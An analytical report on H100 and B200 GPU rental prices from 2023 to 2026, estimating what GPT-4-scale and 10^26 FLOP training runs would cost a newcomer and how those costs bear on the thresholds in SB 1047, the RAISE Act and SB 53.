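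Rents fell most at the cheap end of the market. The bottom of the contract range fell 19%, from $1.80 to $1.45, while the top fell only 7%. The top of the on-demand range stayed at $3.00 all year. A newcomer that found a contract at $1.45 in October could have done a GPT-4-scale training run for $21 million, provided it had a use for the rest of the year's hours.

Silicon Data compiles an index of short-term H100 rents from cloud, broker and marketplace listings. The index fell 23%, from $3.06 an hour in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025, according to *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025). SemiAnalysis' on-demand price fell by a similar 20% between the same two quarters. In August, Silicon Data's index stayed within a band of about 1.7%, according to *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index* (2026), a guide to the company's figures.

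Crosley's headline figure is a much larger drop of 64% from a peak of $8 in late 2024. But the market was already far below $8 by September 2024, when the index cited in the same article stood at $3.06.

### Amazon's June price cut

Amazon's list price fell far more than contract rents did. Yun (2025) announced in *Announcing up to 45% price reduction for Amazon EC2 NVIDIA GPU-accelerated instances* that on-demand H100s would cost 44% less from 1 June. Customers who committed to one or three years got reductions of 25% to 45%, depending on the plan. On-demand A100s became 33% cheaper.

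A 44% cut lowers Amazon's 2023 rate of $12.29 per H100-hour to $6.88, the rate Holori listed in April 2026. At Amazon's on-demand price, the cut would have reduced the bill for a GPT-4-scale run of nearly 15 million GPU-hours from $181 million to $101 million. No other price change in 2025 saved as much on paper, but a careful buyer of that many hours would not have paid either rate.

Yun presented the cut, which nearly halved the price, as a way of passing on savings from Amazon's growing scale. But the same announcement described GPUs as scarce because demand had outpaced supply, which would normally push prices up. Competition seems a more likely motive. Amazon charged about four and a half times the middle of SemiAnalysis' on-demand range before the cut, and still charged two and a half times the middle of that range afterwards.

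On-demand rents at other providers slipped over the two months after Amazon's cut. *Why GPU Cloud Pricing Is So Confusing in 2026* (2026), a guide from the hosting company Cantech, argues that the cut put pressure on the entire market, but neoclouds were already so much cheaper than Amazon that few of them would have needed to respond.

Amazon's cut may have had a larger effect on the composite, which fell from $3.34 in the second quarter to $2.79 in July while the contract midpoint fell by only $0.10. If Amazon's on-demand rate made up 10% of the composite, the cut would have lowered the composite by $0.54, almost all of the $0.55 drop. The true share may be smaller, since SemiAnalysis prefers prices that move with the market over static list prices.

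### How a faster chip lowers the old chip's rent

A B200 does about 2.3 times as much arithmetic per hour as an H100 at the same precision. A renter who could use either chip equally well would therefore pay at most about 43% as much per hour for an H100 as for a B200. When B200 rents fall, H100 owners have to cut their prices or lose customers.

Modal's *How much does it cost to run NVIDIA B200 GPUs in 2025?* (2025) lists B200 rents from July 2025. The table shows these rents divided by 2.3, next to H100 rents at the time. The H100 figures are Amazon's own price for Amazon and SemiAnalysis' July ranges for the rest.

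| Provider and terms | B200 rent | H100 rent at equal value | Actual H100 rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambda, one year | $3.49 | $1.52 | $1.70–2.00 |
| RunPod, one year | about $5.09 | $2.21 | $1.70–2.00 |
| Lambda, on demand | $3.79 | $1.65 | $2.25–3.00 |
| RunPod, on demand | $5.99 | $2.60 | $2.25–3.00 |
| Amazon, on demand | $14.24 | $6.19 | $6.88 |

The H100 was overpriced compared with Lambda's B200s, but one-year H100 contracts were a bargain compared with RunPod's B200s. The two chips were therefore renting at fairly close to equal value, as we would expect if renters were comparing them. We can't tell from this which chip's price was influencing the other's, since a company with new B200s to rent would also look at H100 rents when setting its price.

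If a B200 did the full 2.3 times the work of an H100, a GPT-4-scale run at Lambda's one-year B200 rate would have cost $22 million, against $27 million on H100s at the July midpoint. At a speed-up of about 1.9 times, the costs would have been equal. Reflection AI's low utilization on GB300s suggests that many renters would have gotten less than that.

Patel and colleagues had worked through a harsher case in March 2025. They estimated that the GB200 NVL72, a rack that links 72 Blackwell chips so closely that they can work almost as one, would cut the cost of training by 56% compared with the H100. If the rack set the market price and rented for $2.20 per GPU-hour, an H100 would have to rent for $0.98 to compete. They put the saving at 75% for running finished models, which by the same reasoning gives an H100 rent of $0.55.

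H100 rents never came close to those levels, mainly because Blackwell rents didn't fall to $2.20. Even Lambda's three-year B200 rate was $2.99 in July. Patel and colleagues' forecasting method helps explain why Blackwell pushed H100 rents down only gradually. It weights each kind of chip by how many are already installed, so a new chip lowers the market price only as owners install more of it.

### Huang's warning about Hopper

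At Nvidia's conference in March 2025, Jensen Huang repeated an earlier remark that "when Blackwell starts shipping in volume, you couldn't give Hoppers away", according to Rev's *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2025). He said Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, was "fine" in some circumstances, though not many, and joked that he was Nvidia's "chief revenue destroyer".

The remark came right after a chart showing Blackwell running a reasoning model with 40 times Hopper's performance. That figure was for running models, and came from simulations of data centres with a fixed supply of electricity. Developers who rent chips for training pay by the chip-hour, and the gain per chip-hour is far less than 40-fold.

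Even for running models, Blackwell's advantage depended on the conditions. Lockwood (2025), in *GTC 2025 recap*, read Huang's presentation as giving 2 million tokens per second from a megawatt of Hopper chips and 9.2 million from a megawatt of GB200s at the same speed for each user, or 4.6 times as many. Lockwood also noticed that Huang had calculated revenue by multiplying 2.5 million tokens per second by $10 per million tokens and got $25 million per second instead of $25. Lockwood still thought Huang had conveyed the broad conclusion that Blackwell would earn far more from the same electricity.

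Huang had a commercial interest in promoting Blackwell, but the orders were real. The four largest American clouds bought 1.3 million Hopper GPUs in 2024 and had already bought 1.8 million Blackwell GPUs by March 2025, according to Futuriom's *NVIDIA's CEO Talks Up AI Factories* (2025). Each Blackwell GPU could do 2.3 times as much arithmetic as an H100, so the Blackwell order was equivalent to about 4.1 million H100s. Anyone negotiating a long H100 contract that spring knew that a lot of competing capacity was coming. Patel and colleagues advised providers to lock customers into long terms before prices fell further, and noted that customers might prefer short terms for the same reason.

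### How much of the fall Blackwell explains

The midpoint of one-year H100 contract prices fell from $3.05 in the first half of 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025. It had already reached $2.00 in the fourth quarter of 2024, so 78% of the fall came before 2025. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) dates the first shipments of GB200 systems to November 2024 and volume shipments to spring 2025. Amazon began renting out B200s on 15 May 2025. Because hardly anyone could rent Blackwell chips before 2025, they did not directly take customers from the H100 in 2023 or 2024.

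Expectations of Blackwell could have lowered prices sooner. A customer who signed a one-year contract in late 2024 would still be paying for H100s in late 2025, when Blackwell would be common, and so had good reason to ask for a discount. If Blackwell caused the decline in late 2024, as Patel and colleagues say, and all of the 2025 decline too, it accounts for $0.60 of the total $1.35 decline, or 44%.

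That is an upper limit, because the oversupply of H100s that drove rents down in 2024 persisted. SemiAnalysis reports that until late 2025 providers held large inventories and competed hard on price to keep their chips rented while they could. Providers also worried about how the next generation of chips would affect rents, so the effects of oversupply and Blackwell are hard to separate. Still, contract prices didn't move in the spring, when volume shipments of Blackwell began. They fell by $0.20 between the second quarter and August, as B200s became easier to rent, which is consistent with Blackwell having a modest effect.

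Blackwell was not yet a usable substitute for the H100 in the largest training runs. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball found that nobody was training frontier-scale models on the GB200 NVL72, because its hardware was unreliable and its software immature. They calculated that the GB200 NVL72 had to be 1.6 times as fast as the H100 to match it on total cost. One faulty part could force an operator to take all 72 chips out of service. Providers told Nanos and colleagues that setting up a rack again after replacing its internal cabling took from nine hours to several days. Nvidia did not release the firmware meant to make the racks stable until November.

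Nanos and colleagues also saw many organisations hesitate to move to Blackwell. The customers they interviewed still bought H100 and H200 clusters most often.

SemiAnalysis found that demand for H100s held firm in late 2025, and in many cases grew, as more companies adopted open-weight models and AI use increased. Most of the industry had expected H100 rents to drop steeply as more Blackwell chips came online, but the contract midpoint rose by two or three cents in November and stayed there in December.

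Blackwell rents had also stopped pushing H100 rents down much. At the start of 2026, a B200 rented for slightly less than $5 an hour and an H100 for just under $2, according to Digital Citizen (2026). Dividing the B200's rent by 2.3, its speed relative to the H100, gives about $2.15, so the H100 was, if anything, cheaper per unit of computation.

Blackwell therefore probably caused around a fifth of the fall in contract rents since early 2023, roughly the part that happened in 2025. Its share could be larger if expectations of the new chips lowered rents a lot in late 2024, but more than half seems unlikely.

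### The dispute over how long GPUs keep their value

Whether providers could keep H100 rents so low mattered to both owners and renters. It depended on how many years a chip can earn money. A company that buys a GPU depreciates it, which means spreading the cost over the chip's expected life in its accounts. If it assumes a longer life, it reports a smaller cost and a larger profit each year.

In November 2025 Michael Burry, the investor who predicted the 2008 housing collapse, accused large technology companies of overstating those lifetimes. Fortune (2025) reported that he called the practice "one of the most common frauds in the modern era". According to the newsletter The Dig, Burry argued that cloud companies depreciate Nvidia hardware over five or six years although its real economic life is two or three. He estimated that this would understate depreciation across the industry by about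 $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He later compared Nvidia to Cisco, the network equipment maker at the centre of the dot-com boom (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Big Short’ investor Michael Burry warns Nvidia is the Cisco equivalent*).

Applying the assumption to a single H100 shows how much it matters. The table uses Patel and Nishball's set-up cost of $39,750 and their figure of $0.32 an hour for power, cooling and space. We assume that the chip is always rented and leave out interest and staff costs.

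| Assumed life | Depreciation per hour | Total cost per hour | Profit or loss at $1.70 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $2.27 | $2.59 | −$0.89 |
| 3 years | $1.51 | $1.83 | −$0.13 |
| 5 years | $0.91 | $1.23 | +$0.47 |
| 6 years | $0.76 | $1.08 | +$0.62 |

If Burry was right, providers were renting out H100s below cost in October 2025, and a newcomer could not have counted on such prices for long. If the chips instead last six years, providers earned a comfortable margin at the same rent.

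CoreWeave, which has used a six-year depreciation schedule since 2023, answered with evidence from its own contracts. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, said in November that its A100s, a model released in 2020, were fully booked. When a contract for a batch of H100s expired, the same customer or a new one immediately took them at 95% of the original price (Longport's *Is the trillion-dollar AI investment return exaggerated?*). In December, a CoreWeave executive said H100s had sold out and many customers were renewing for several years at about 5% below their original rate, according to Wallstreetcn's *Is the GPU depreciation too long?* (2025).

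Huang later made a similar case for Nvidia on X, describing its computing hardware as a durable, productive asset that renters want (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). By then H100 rents had risen again. His description is hard to reconcile with his warning in March 2025 that nobody would take a Hopper for free.

CoreWeave's renewals at 95% of the old price may be consistent with the 44% fall in one-year contract prices, depending on the original rent. Large customers got the best deals of December 2023 for about $2 an hour, and 95% of that is $1.90, which was within the normal range for new contracts in October 2025. A customer renewing a $3 contract at $2.85 would have been paying far more than the market rate. Nanos and colleagues also found that CoreWeave was the only cloud that consistently commanded premium prices, so its renewals are good evidence that customers still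 wanted old chips but weaker evidence of what a typical H100 was worth.

SemiAnalysis, which arranges some rentals itself, has supporting evidence from outside CoreWeave. By early 2026 it was seeing customers renew H100s at exactly the rates they had signed two or three years earlier, although the market had tightened by then.

Both sides had money at stake. Burry had bet against Nvidia's shares, and CoreWeave's reported profits depend on the six-year schedule. Nvidia's shares fell 14% between the disclosure of Burry's bet and March 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Was Michael Burry Right About AI Stocks for the Wrong Reason?* (2026). CoreWeave's fell 40% over the same months, but investors had wider worries about AI spending, and SemiAnalysis points out that neocloud shares were weak even while rents were rising.

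Rental prices suggest that Burry underestimated the H100's useful life but was partly right about the timing of its cost. By October 2025, an H100 from early 2023 was well into the two to three years Burry estimated, yet it could still earn $1.38 an hour after hosting costs. That was about half the $2.73 it could have earned when new, so equal annual charges over six years put too little of the cost in the early years.

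The date of purchase also mattered greatly. An owner who set up an H100 in early 2023 for $50,000 and signed a new one-year contract each year at the going rate would have collected about $60,000 after hosting costs by early 2026. Before interest, that owner would have made a profit even if the chip was then worthless. An owner who paid $39,750 in late 2024 would have collected about $27,000 after two such contracts, and would have needed another year at the October 2025 rent to recover the rest.

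## What a 10^26 FLOP run would have cost a newcomer in 2025

A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, nearly five times as many as a GPT-4-scale run. At $1.70 an hour, the lowest contract price of 2025, those hours would have cost $119 million. A newcomer would have paid more than that for a finished model, because cloud companies rarely rent out tens of thousands of connected chips for just three months, and the final run is only one part of developing a model. Depending on the assumptions, the total ranges from $165 million to almost $1 billion.

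### Why 10^26 FLOP matters

The 10^26 FLOP threshold matters because governments have used it to decide which models to watch, not because anything special happens to a model at that point. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) required developers to report to the US government on models trained with more computation than this. GPT-4 had used about a fifth as much, so the order was aimed at the next generation of models.

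President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A month later Elon Musk's xAI released Grok-3, the first model above 10^26 FLOP in the data behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). California used the same figure in SB 53, a law on frontier models that took effect in January 2026. A 2026 federal order, published in the Federal Register, leaves the threshold to the director of the National Security Agency rather than fixing a number, and developers take part voluntarily.

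By mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, the European Union's threshold for models that pose "systemic risks". It put only two above 10^26. Its estimate for Grok-3, 4.6 × 10^26, is fairly firm. It lists the other, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, but calls that figure speculative and thinks the true one could be as low as 5 × 10^25.

GPT-4.5 may also belong on the list of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's table gives a rough estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but its separate estimate of how many chips OpenAI used, and for how many days, implies 1.2 to 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilization. Even the smallest cluster and shortest run in that estimate would match the table's figure only if utilization was about 21%.

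As of July 2026, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was Grok 4's, another xAI model, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace the record doubles about every five months, so some developers have probably passed 10^27 FLOP without announcing it. Growth has been uneven, however. According to Epoch, the final run for OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5.

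### The bill for 70 million GPU-hours

At the standard 40% utilization and 16-bit precision, 10^26 FLOP takes 70.2 million H100-hours. The table shows what those hours would cost at the main prices from earlier sections.

| Price per H100-hour | Kind of price | Date | Cost of a 10^26 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8.00 | Reported peak, terms not given | 2023 | $562 million |
| $6.88 | Amazon, on demand | From June 2025 | $483 million |
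| $3.05 | One-year contract, midpoint | First half of 2023 | $214 million |
| $2.00 | One-year contract, midpoint | Fourth quarter of 2024 | $140 million |
| $1.95 | One-year contract, midpoint | First half of 2025 | $137 million |
| $1.70 | One-year contract, midpoint | October 2025 | $119 million |

A newcomer that signed a contract in October 2025 instead of in the spring would have saved $18 million. The choice of seller mattered far more, since Amazon's on-demand price was four times the October contract price.

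The next table keeps the price at $1.70 and changes how fast the chips work.

| Assumption | GPU-hours | Cost at $1.70 an hour | H100s for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 20% utilization | 140 million | $239 million | 65,000 |
| 16-bit, 30% utilization | 94 million | $159 million | 43,300 |
| 16-bit, 35% utilization | 80 million | $136 million | 37,200 |
| 16-bit, 40% utilization | 70 million | $119 million | 32,500 |
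| 16-bit, 50% utilization | 56 million | $95 million | 26,000 |
| 8-bit, 1.2 times the speed of the 40% case | 59 million | $99 million | 27,100 |
| 8-bit, 1.5 times the speed of the 40% case | 47 million | $80 million | 21,700 |

Meta averaged 35% utilization on Llama 3.1 405B, so a newcomer that planned for 40% would be counting on doing better than Meta. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the same formula for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. They assumed $1.50–3.00 per GPU-hour and 15–35% utilization, partly to allow for the H800's slower connections. For 10^26 FLOP, those assumptions give a cost of between $120 million, at the lowest price and highest utilization, and $562 million, at the highest price and lowest utilization. The higher figure is also what the run would cost at $8 per GPU-hour with 40% utilization.

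Later training stages can also raise the cost. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than ordinary training because the model spends much of the time generating answers, which involves less arithmetic per second. Denain and Wu put its utilization at 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. If a tenth of the 10^26 FLOP goes into reinforcement learning at 10% utilization and the rest runs at 40%, the total rises from 70 million to 91 million GPU-hours. At $1.70 per GPU-hour, the cost rises from $119 million to $155 million.

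### Renting 32,500 H100s for three months

Finishing the run in 90 days at 40% utilization takes about 32,500 H100s, twice as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The auction prices of August 2024, which would put the bill as low as $70 million, applied only to small amounts of spare GPU time. A newcomer would need the entire spare capacity of more than 60 resellers of the size Cheah describes, and the resellers' chips would not be connected to one another.

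Cheah expected GPUs in large clusters to keep renting for at least $2.90 an hour, because customers who need such a cluster have no alternative. At that price the run would cost $204 million. SemiAnalysis doesn't divide its contract survey by cluster size, so it doesn't show whether large clusters carried a premium in 2025. Big customers can often bargain for a discount, but few sellers had enough chips to fill this order.

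The length of the contract is a bigger problem than the hourly rate. A one-year contract for 32,500 H100s at $1.70 per GPU-hour costs $484 million, and a 90-day run uses only a quarter of the hours. The usual 25% prepayment is $121 million, slightly more than the run's hours would cost at that rate. A newcomer with no other use for the chips would pay $6.89 per GPU-hour used, almost exactly Amazon's on-demand rate.

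SemiAnalysis tracks shorter contracts of three and six months, also with 25% paid in advance, but it sells those prices instead of publishing them. San Francisco Compute once offered 1,024 H100s for a month at an hourly price 20% higher than competitors charged on a one-year contract. At the same premium, renting 32,500 chips for 90 days would have cost about $143 million in late 2025. A provider would probably have wanted more for that many chips, because it would have had to find new customers for all of them at once when the run ended.

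The newcomer could instead sign for a year and sublet the other nine months. Renting out every remaining hour at $1.45, the bottom of the October contract range, would reduce its net cost to $173 million. If a fifth of those hours went unsold, the net cost would be $235 million, or $3.35 for each hour the run used. Offering that many chips at once could also lower the rental price.

Another solution is to train more slowly on fewer chips. The table assumes a one-year contract at $1.70 an hour and 40% utilization.

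| Length of the run | H100s needed | Cost of a one-year contract | 25% prepayment | Share of hours the run uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 32,500 | $484 million | $121 million | 25% |
| 180 days | 16,300 | $242 million | $61 million | 49% |
| 365 days | 8,000 | $119 million | $30 million | 100% |

A year-long run on 8,000 chips wastes no rented time and needs a quarter of the prepayment. More providers could supply a cluster of that size, and the run would have fewer interruptions because it uses fewer chips. But the model would be finished nine months later. Models lose their lead quickly, as Llama 3.1 405B did, so a newcomer hoping to sell access to a leading model could lose more from the delay than it saved on rent.

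According to Cheah, the largest developers had by late 2024 outgrown clusters of about 1,000 nodes, which cost more than $50 million to build. A node normally means a server of eight GPUs, but the price fits 1,000 single H100s better. At that size, a cluster would need eight years to perform 10^26 FLOP.

### What the final run leaves out

Developers test their methods on smaller models before committing to a large run, and some large runs fail. At $1.70 per GPU-hour, abandoning a 90-day run after 30 days would waste $40 million.

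Cottier and colleagues estimate that development takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run, with a median of 2.2, but they base this on a few older projects. The smaller published versions of GPT-3 accounted for at least 14% of the total compute, and the true share outside the main run was almost certainly higher. For BLOOM, smaller models took 63% of the compute. Meta's OPT-175B team put the total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run. Cottier and colleagues chose 4 as the upper end because a developer could plausibly need several large experiments first.

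The multiple appears higher in company accounts. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate, and Denain and Wu attribute 9.6% of that to the final runs of released models. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. This compute spending was therefore about ten times the cost of the final runs at OpenAI, eight times at Z.ai and four times at MiniMax.

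The OpenAI figure depends on a guess about accounting. Press reports of investor documents from September 2024 gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, so it doubled the $1 billion to estimate 2024 spending. The documents also relied on projections for the final quarter.

These company-wide multiples are too high for a newcomer planning a single model. They include basic research, synthetic data and unreleased models, some of which will benefit later products. In principle, a newcomer can also skip experiments whose results others have published. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai's does not. MiniMax's share also drops to about 12% when its video models are excluded. Three companies are too few to show how much a newcomer saves by following others.

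On the other hand, Cottier and colleagues' multiple is a ratio of FLOP, not dollars. Denain and Wu note that chips sit idle between jobs or while engineers find faults, and that this happens more often during experiments than during final runs. Development that uses 2.2 times the FLOP of the final run would therefore cost somewhat more than 2.2 times as much.

MiniMax spent $141 million on research and development compute in the year to September 2025, almost exactly the price of one 10^26 FLOP run at $2 per GPU-hour.

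Staff are the next largest expense. They made up 29–49% of development costs for the four models Cottier and colleagues examined, or 19–33% excluding equity. These percentages count hardware at an owner's cost. A renter pays more for computing, so staff would be a smaller part of the total. Cottier and colleagues put a typical employee's total cost at $330,000 a year, with a 90% range of $210,000 to $690,000. GPT-4 had 284 listed contributors, but Cottier and colleagues assumed that a typical contributor gave it about a fifth of their working time, equivalent to about 57 full-time people in all.

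Cottier and colleagues left out the cost of acquiring data, which could be substantial at this scale. A conventional model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would have to train on 41 trillion tokens to use 10^26 FLOP, compared with the 15.6 trillion Meta used. A larger model would need less text but would cost more to run afterwards.

### A low and a high budget

The following table combines these costs. Both budgets assume a one-year H100 contract. The amounts for data and storage are guesses, since none of the sources gives a price for them at this scale.

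| | Low budget | High budget |
|---|---|---|
| Price per H100-hour | $1.70 (midpoint, October 2025) | $2.10 (top of the range, first half of 2025) |
| Average utilization in the final run | 40% | 30% |
| H100s rented for the year | 9,600 | 43,300 |
| Length of the final run | 304 days | 90 days |
| Final run, including later training stages | $119 million | $197 million |
| Experiments and failed runs | $24 million (0.2 times the final run) | $590 million (3 times the final run) |
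| Unused hours in the contract | None | $11 million |
| Staff for one year | $17 million (50 people at $330,000) | $138 million (200 people at $690,000) |
| Data and storage | $5 million | $50 million |
| Total | About $165 million | About $990 million |

The low budget is enough only if nearly everything works the first time. The team would have two months for experiments and then ten for the final run, with no time to start again. If experiments and failures brought total compute to the median of 2.2 times the final run, the budget would rise to about $284 million. A 90-day run on a one-year contract would raise the budget to about $506 million, unless the newcomer could sublet the unused hours.

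In the high budget, little of the one-year contract goes unused, because the final run takes a quarter of the year and experiments fill almost all the rest. A one-year minimum is therefore much less of a burden for a laboratory with a large research programme than for a company that wants one model.

Arcee's whole project cost about three times as much as its final run, if it paid around $4 per GPU-hour. Applying that ratio to a $119 million run suggests a total of roughly $360 million, which is between the two results.

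### Laws that count dollars

Lawmakers in California and New York at first paired a threshold of 10^26 FLOP with a cost threshold of $100 million. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to a new model only if its training exceeded both. Under the bill's text, included in AGORA's database of AI laws as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), developers would have calculated the cost from "the average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training".

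The dollar condition was a late addition. An earlier draft covered any model above 10^26 FLOP, as well as smaller ones of similar ability, according to *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz. This change let supporters reassure start-ups, and the campaign page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* emphasised that the bill affected only models costing more than $100 million.

On the standard assumptions, a 10^26 FLOP run costs less than $100 million if H100s rent for less than about $1.42 an hour. The midpoint of one-year contract prices never fell that low. But a quarter of the contract prices in SemiAnalysis' October 2025 survey were at or below $1.45, the rate at which the run would have cost $102 million, so some customers may have been paying less than $1.42.

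More efficient training raises that rate to $1.78 at 50% utilization, or to $1.71 with 8-bit arithmetic that is 1.2 times as fast. Either improvement would have brought a 10^26 run just under $100 million at the October midpoint. SB 1047 could therefore have covered a less efficient developer but not a more efficient one, even if both models took the same amount of arithmetic to train.

SB 1047 also left room for argument about what counts as the average market price, since it required only that the developer assess the cost "reasonably". A 10^26 FLOP run in October 2025 would have cost $119 million at the midpoint of contract prices, but $199 million at SemiAnalysis' composite price. From 2026 the $100 million threshold would have risen with consumer prices, so inflation and falling GPU rental prices would both have made it easier to stay below the threshold.

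SB 1047's separate rule for modified models covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP at a cost of more than $10 million. At 40% utilization, that much compute costs $36 million when GPUs rent for $1.70 an hour. The hourly price would have had to fall below $0.47 before the dollar condition exempted anyone.

New York's RAISE Act began with a similar definition. The version in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required more than 10^26 FLOP and a "compute cost" above $100 million. That cost covered only the final training run, priced at average published cloud rates in the United States. Published prices are generally higher than negotiated ones, so using them meant fewer developers could have fallen below the $100 million threshold. At $2.60 an hour, the middle of SemiAnalysis' on-demand range in October 2025, a 10^26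 FLOP run costs $183 million.

The original RAISE Act also covered models that a developer had trained on a frontier model's outputs, a method called distillation, if the compute cost more than $5 million. A distilled model that took as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek-V3 would have cost $5.6 million to train at $2 per GPU-hour, enough to be covered, but only $4.7 million at $1.70.

New York has since dropped both the $100 million condition and the part on distillation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and an amended version without them on 27 March 2026, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It defines a frontier model only by training compute, which must exceed 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning and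 reinforcement learning. California's SB 53 has the same definition.

Both laws still use a dollar threshold, but it now applies to the company's revenue instead of the cost of the run. The strictest duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A start-up that spent $119 million on a 10^26 run would normally have much less revenue than that. It would still have to publish basic information about the model and report serious safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. It would not have to publish a full plan for managing catastrophic risks until its revenue passed the threshold.

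GPU rental prices therefore no longer affect which models either law covers, but cheaper computing still lets more developers train models above 10^26 FLOP. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 (10 to 80 across its scenarios) and more than 200 by 2030. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definition.

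## 2026: rents rise again, and what both runs cost now

H100 rents rose for most of 2026 after the low of October 2025. Silicon Data's index of short-term H100 rents was $3.08 an hour in late November, 57% higher than a year earlier and almost the same as in September 2024. At that price, a GPT-4-scale run costs about $45 million and a run of 10^26 FLOP about $216 million. The newer B200 rents for much more per hour but costs almost the same per operation. Some rents began to fall in November, but it isn't yet clear how far they will drop.

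### From idle chips to sold out

This table completes SemiAnalysis' public price history, again with a GPT-4-scale run costed at the middle of each contract range.

| 2026 | Composite | On demand | One-year contract, typically 25% prepaid | GPT-4-scale run at contract price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | $2.82 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.50–2.05 | $26 million |
| February | $2.83 | Sold out | $1.80–2.35 | $31 million |
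| March | $2.80 | Sold out | $2.00–2.70 | $35 million |
| April | Not given | Sold out | $2.10–2.70 | $35 million |

The midpoint of one-year contract prices rose 38%, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, with most of the rise after January. According to SemiAnalysis, customers took nearly all the remaining capacity in January and February. By March it was almost impossible to rent an H100, H200 or B200 for any length of time, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

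Providers used their stronger position to tighten contract terms as well as raise prices. Tunguz (2026) reports that CoreWeave raised its prices by 20% and its minimum contract from one year to three. Other providers asked for larger prepayments and chose start and end dates that suited them. Some of the largest neoclouds stopped renting out single servers.

SemiAnalysis' public table stops in April, so the evidence for later months comes mainly from indexes of short-term rents. Ornn, which runs a trading platform for computing, put the H100 at $3.28 an hour on 7 September, up from $2.69 a month earlier, according to 정. That increase added $41 million to the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run.

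B200 rents rose much faster. The next table tracks Ornn's B200 index, using figures from Tunguz, 정, *輝達 B200 租賃報價回落 Kalshi 交易員：難回前高* (TechNews 科技新報, Taiwan, 2026) and *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026). The last of these reposts an article from the Chinese financial news service Cailianshe. The November peak is calculated from the 8.8% fall that followed it. The last column assumes 40% utilization.

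| Date in 2026 | Ornn's B200 rent per hour | Cost of a 10^26 run |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | $2.31 | $71 million |
| April | $4.95 | $153 million |
| 30 May | $6.11 | $189 million |
| 7 September | $6.75 | $208 million |
| 8 November | about $9.95 | $307 million |
| 23 November | $9.07 | $280 million |

The starting point for the fourfold rise looks unusually low. Digital Citizen had put the B200 at just under $5 an hour at the start of the year, and from that price the rise to $9.07 is about 80%.

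### Why rents rose

Supply was growing quickly all this time. JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of new AI chips would rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026, according to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Rents rose anyway, so demand must have grown even faster.

Much of the new demand came from running models rather than training them. SemiAnalysis gives the most weight to AI agents, which break a task into many steps and call a model at each one, often with several agents working at once. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to more than $25 billion in a single quarter, helped by its coding agent, Claude Code. Image and video generators such as Nano Banana and Seedance added to demand because users make many versions before they are satisfied. Tunguz reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company was giving up projects because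 it lacked enough computing power.

SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in a lively rental market, but H200 prices support its account. The H200 computes as fast as the H100 and differs mainly in having more and faster memory, which helps most when running a model. On 7 September Ornn put the H200's rental price at $4.56 an hour, 39% above the H100's. If most renters had wanted the chips for training, they would have had little reason to pay that much extra.

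The shortage of new chips also pushed customers back to older ones. 정 attributes the rise in H100 rents to companies that couldn't get enough chips from Blackwell or its successor, Rubin. Competition from Blackwell had helped hold H100 rents down in 2025, but Blackwell's higher price now pulled them up. At Silicon Data's late-November price of $7.21 an hour for a B200, an H100 would be worth about $3.17 an hour in proportion to the work it does, and its actual rent was $3.08.

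Rising memory prices held back supply. SemiAnalysis estimated that in the first quarter of 2026, contract prices would reach about four times their year-earlier level for LPDDR5 and about five times for DDR5, two common kinds of memory chip. Server makers protected themselves by raising prices by more than their costs had risen. Some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned new clusters because they no longer expected a good enough return.

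Higher prices for the memory that sits beside the GPU have only a small direct effect on rent. Sean (2026), in *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*, reports a forecast that this high-bandwidth memory will rise from $1.67 to $3.70 per gigabit. A B200 carries roughly 1,500 gigabits, so the increase would add about $3,000 to the cost of a chip, or about 7 cents an hour over five years of constant rental. Nvidia could add its own margin, but even then the bigger effect of expensive memory in 2026 was probably that some clusters weren't built.

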